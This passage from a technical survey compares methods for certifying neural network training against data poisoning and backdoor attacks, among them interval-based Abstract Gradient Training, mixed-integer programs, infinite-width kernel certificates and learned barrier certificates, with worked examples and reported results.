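| Average with one changed label | −11 to −9 | −6.5 to −3.5 |
| Weight after the step | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.25 to 1.75 |

Without an attack, the weight after two steps is 1.5, and the model predicts 4.5 for x = 3. The certificate guarantees a prediction between 3.75 and 5.25 under any permitted attack. If a backdoor trigger can also move the test input by up to 0.2, AGT computes the bounds for all x between 2.8 and 3.2, which widens the guaranteed range to between 3.5 and 5.6.

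The interval for w is wider than the range of weights an attack can produce, which is 1.35 to 1.65. When AGT computes the upper limit at step 2, it starts from a weight of 1.1 but uses a gradient that is only possible when the weight is 0.9, and no single run can have both.

### How the intervals become too wide

This mismatch gets worse at every step. If h is half the width of the interval, AGT's calculation gives

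new h = 1.5h + 0.1,

whereas the true range follows new h = 0.5h + 0.1. After ten steps, the true half-width is 0.2 and AGT's is 11.3. AGT then allows weights from about −9 to 13, which is useless for a model whose clean weight is almost exactly 2.

The factor of 1.5 is 1 + ηL, the same factor that made the stability bounds for non-convex losses grow exponentially. The loss in this example is convex, so training shrinks the differences, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for that. Smaller steps don't help. With η = 0.01, training needs about 135 steps to make the same progress, and AGT's half-width reaches 145.

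More data per batch helps. If the learner has a thousand copies of each of the four examples and the adversary can still change only one label, the half-width after ten steps is about 0.011. This fits Sosnin and colleagues' advice that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

Other causes of wide intervals appear only in larger models. Interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. The usual loss for multi-class classification is also hard to bound tightly, so AGT does better on regression and two-class problems. In one two-class problem with 128 hidden units, allowing five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing slightly altered inputs in 200 examples, because a flip moves a label across its whole range.

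### What AGT certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on four tasks, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. On each task, they trained with large batches and made at most three passes through the data.

| Task | Model | Weights trained | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 units | all | 10,000 | 1 |
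| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Linear classifier on 32 features | all | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units | dense layer | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles for a self-driving car | Convolutional layers and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | dense layers | 10,000 | 2 |

The electricity dataset has about two million records with 11 features each. AGT gave an informative bound on the squared error even when the adversary could alter all 10,000 examples in every batch by a limited amount. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds.

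For MNIST, the adversary could only flip labels, so the learner could safely reduce the images to 32 features first. Each batch contained the whole training set, so three passes took three gradient steps. AGT's certified accuracy (the share of test inputs it proves will be classified correctly under every permitted attack) beat that of Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomized smoothing when there were few flips. It never beat that of Levine and Feizi's voting method, which used 3,000 networks, but AGT took only seconds and needed one model. The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks because AGT's model here was linear.

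The retinal experiment is closer to a realistic use. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans of one rare disease, drusen. They then fine-tuned the dense layer on batches that were half drusen scans, any of which might be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. When the adversary altered inputs by more than 0.02, about 500 examples were enough to do this. Beyond these points, the certificate can't guarantee that fine-tuning improved the network. (An appendix to the 2024 paper gives the share of new data per batch as 30% instead of half, which would make 600 labels a third of it.)

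Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, a change of 0.009 to the test inputs lowered the certified accuracy below 50%. Part of this drop may come from the loose test-time bounds, and Sosnin and colleagues note that tighter ones exist.

In the steering experiment, the adversary could change only labels. The bound on the squared error grew with the number of changed labels and depended strongly on how far the adversary could move each one. AGT took 53 seconds per step, compared with 42 for ordinary training. The paper states that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its timings for the retinal scans are 0.96 seconds for AGT and 0.10 for ordinary training.

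### Solving for the worst attack

AGT does not track how the weights depend on each other or on which examples are corrupted. An optimization solver can account for both if the whole calculation is written as equations and inequalities. Some of the variables must be whole numbers, so the problem is a mixed-integer program.

For each training example, a variable that must be 0 or 1 records whether the adversary corrupts it, and these variables may add up to at most n. A ReLU unit with input u and output z needs another such variable, a. If u always lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the inequalities

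z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u − L(1 − a), z ≤ Ua

force z to equal u when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. The variable a is also the slope of the unit, so the program can reuse it when it computes gradients. The remaining difficulty is that training multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes the constraints quadratic.

Sosnin and colleagues compared several versions of this program on 128 two-dimensional points. The model was a linear classifier on ten features (including a constant), trained for 14 steps. The adversary could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the intervals for the ten weights.

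| Method | One step at a time | Five steps at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT with intervals | 339.7 | – | – |
| Products and 0-or-1 choices both relaxed | 311.3 | 243.7 | 207.7 |
| Only the 0-or-1 choices relaxed | 296.4 | 233.5 | 201.9 |
| Only the products relaxed | 207.5 | 55.8 | 16.6 |
| Nothing relaxed | 198.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 |

Relaxing a choice means allowing fractions, such as half-corrupting an example. Relaxing a product means replacing it with linear limits. If two numbers between 0 and 1 are both 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the linear limits allow anything from 0 to 0.5. In this test, fractional choices caused most of the looseness in the bound, and relaxing the products added little when the solver treated all 14 steps together.

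The exact intervals were about 22 times narrower than AGT's, but took 54 minutes to compute instead of two seconds. Solving five steps at a time took about 15 hours, probably because each group after the first starts from a range of possible weights, whereas the full run starts from known ones.

If only one of the 128 labels can be flipped, training a model for every possible flip is a simpler way to get the same answer. Sosnin and colleagues did this as a check, and for every weight they found flips that reached the computed limits. Enumeration soon becomes impractical, because there are about 265 million ways to flip five of the 128 labels and infinitely many ways to alter an input.

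Even exact intervals for the weights can give loose bounds on predictions. Suppose one attack leads to the weights (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). The intervals also include (1, 1), so if the model outputs the sum of its weights, the upper bound is 2, even though both attacks produce an output of 1.

### One step at a time or the whole run

MIBP-Cert, by Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz, also uses a mixed-integer program with products of unknowns, but solves one training step at a time. This removes the mismatch in the hand calculation, because the solver must use the same value for the starting weight and for the weight in the gradient. For that example, it would give the true range of 1.35 to 1.65. With several weights, it still loses information between steps, because it passes on only a range for each weight. The first column of the table gives some idea of how much this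 can widen the ranges. With nothing relaxed, the total width was 198.5 when each step was solved separately and 15.3 when the whole run was solved together.

MIBP-Cert also covers fewer types of adversary, according to Sosnin and colleagues, who have a competing method. It allows small changes to all training examples, but can't represent an adversary who can alter only a few examples of their choice but can replace those entirely.

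Sosnin and colleagues' 2026 mixed-integer method includes the test prediction in the same program as the training run. The solver no longer summarizes the trained weights as intervals, so the false combination (1, 1) can't arise. To keep the program finite, the method requires replacement examples to come from a bounded set, such as images with valid pixel values. It uses the hinge loss because a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly, unlike the more common cross-entropy loss.

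The exact method is limited to small problems because the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the number of units times the batch size times the number of steps. The electricity network, with 50 hidden units, batches of 10,000 and about 200 steps, would need roughly 100 million. The 2026 results cover only small linear models, and the 2025 comparison had ten weights. Mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general, so faster computers alone are unlikely to make the method work for large networks. A more immediate use of the method may be to show how much of a loose certificate comes from the calculation and how much from a real weakness in the training.

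### Certificates for infinitely wide networks

Lukas Gosch, Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid modeling each training step. They use the kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model on fixed features, and treat the trained network as a support vector machine. Its weights minimize a convex loss, so an optimization problem can describe them by the conditions that hold at the minimum. The size of that problem depends on the number of training examples, not on the number of training steps or the network's width.

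Gosch and colleagues' *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers altered inputs, including in graph neural networks, which classify linked data points. Sabanayagam and colleagues later extended the approach to altered labels, which are easier to handle because changing them doesn't affect the similarities between inputs. The label certificate is sound and complete, but only for the infinitely wide model.

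Sosnin and colleagues object that the certificate is deterministic only if the network is infinitely wide, which no real network is. The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the margin. Suppose the outputs of a finite network and the infinite model never differ by more than 0.1 on a test input, whichever permitted dataset they are trained on. If the infinite model's worst score is 0.3 above the decision threshold, the finite network's prediction is safe too. If it is only 0.05 above the threshold, the certificate doesn't guarantee the finite network's prediction. This argument requires a proof that the 0.1 limit holds for every permitted poisoned dataset, because checking it on clean data isn't enough.

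### Barrier certificates

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, use a method from control theory. To prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state, engineers look for a barrier certificate. This is a function of the machine's state that is at most zero at the start, is positive in every dangerous state, and cannot go from zero or below to above zero in any permitted step. In training, the state is the list of weights, and each step depends on the training data, which may be poisoned.

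In the one-weight example, a weight is dangerous if it is more than 2.5 from the correct value of 2, and |w − 2| − 2.2 serves as a barrier. The barrier equals −0.2 at the starting weight of 0. Each step halves the distance from 2, and the adversary can add at most 0.1, so a distance of up to 2.2 becomes at most 1.2. The barrier therefore stays below zero however long training lasts, whereas AGT's interval already includes dangerous weights after ten steps.

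Nobody knows how to write down such a function for a large network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as the barrier. They train the original model many times on datasets with different amounts of poisoning, and label the final weights of each run safe if test accuracy has fallen by no more than a chosen threshold, and unsafe otherwise. The barrier network learns from these runs, and the method then reports a radius, the largest change to each input for which the barrier holds. The adversary changes inputs but not labels. The result concerns accuracy on the whole test set, so it doesn't show which individual predictions are safe.

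A barrier learned from examples may fail on other runs. Taheri and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound ε on the probability that an unseen run violates the barrier conditions, which holds with confidence at least 1 − β. Under the simplest bound of this kind, if 690 new runs, all drawn in the same random way, produce no failure, one can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs fail.

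An adversary chooses its attack rather than drawing it at random, so if 1% of the poisoned datasets break the barrier, an adversary who can find one of them will use it. Even with a very small ε, the guarantee may exclude the most harmful attacks, since carefully aligned changes do far more damage than typical ones and almost never arise by chance. Taheri and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering worst-case poisoning, but a bound on the probability of failure establishes this only if it also holds for the attack the adversary would choose.

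In return, the method applies to much larger tasks than the exact methods do. Taheri and colleagues tested it on image classification with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and report non-trivial radii. The method doesn't require knowing the network's architecture or what share of the data is poisoned.

### Competing claims to be first

Three of these papers claim to be the first of their kind. In their 2024 paper on AGT, Sosnin and colleagues claim the first framework that gives provable guarantees for training on manipulated data without changing the model or the learning algorithm. The claim seems fair for limited changes to the data. Gosch and colleagues' kernel certificates, which Sosnin and colleagues call concurrent work, appeared at about the same time but are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

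The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues claims the first sound and complete verification for models trained by gradient steps. Sabanayagam and colleagues already had sound and complete certificates for label poisoning, so the claim to be first depends on excluding their infinite-width model, a distinction Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge. The 2026 formulation covers finite networks, though the exact results so far are for linear ones.

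Taheri and colleagues claim the first unified framework with formal guarantees against attacks in both training and testing. This claim is harder to accept, because AGT's backdoor certificate from 2024 already covers poisoned training data and altered test inputs together, and it becomes an ordinary test-time certificate when no examples are poisoned. FullCert, an interval method that Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz published the same year, also certifies training and inference together. Taheri and colleagues add a way to compute how large a perturbation is tolerable for a chosen loss of accuracy, whereas the earlier methods start from a fixed attack budget.

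### From poisoning certificates to generalization bounds

Sosnin and colleagues also use the region of reachable weights to release private predictions with less noise. The noise has to hide how much one person's data could change a prediction, and for a yes-or-no prediction it is usually set for the maximum change of 1. If AGT certifies that replacing any 15 examples leaves a prediction unchanged, a smoothed measure of the possible change is at most e^(−15β), where β can be a sixth of the privacy parameter. For a privacy parameter of 2, that is about 0.007. The method multiplies this measure by six to set the scale of the noise, which is still about 25 times smaller than usual, but it needs a type of noise that takes extreme values more often.

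Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker adapt this idea to bound the gap between training and test loss. Uniform stability and similar conditions limit this gap, but they have to hold across the datasets that might have been drawn, and a certificate covers only the dataset at hand. They therefore also bound the effect of one further replacement on datasets that differ from it in k examples, multiply each bound by e^(−βk), and call the largest result B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

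expected gap ≤ B × exp(β√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

For n = 10,000, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9. Suppose replacing one example changes the loss by at most (k + 1)/n on any dataset that differs from the observed one in k examples. The largest discounted value is then about 0.0037, reached at k = 99, and the bound on the gap is about 0.014. If the limit were 1/n for every k, the bound would be about 0.0004.

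The certificate therefore has to stay fairly tight for about a hundred replaced examples, or 1% of the data, which is hard for intervals that widen at every step. For much larger k it can be loose, since the discount at 1,000 replacements is about 0.00005, but it must remain finite. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker check this by computing the region rather than assuming it.

The paper reports bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other computational methods with valid proofs, on problems ranging from toy datasets to the final classification layer of a large language model. Its main theorem bounds the gap averaged over possible training sets. The paper also sketches a looser bound on the gap for the single model a user has trained.
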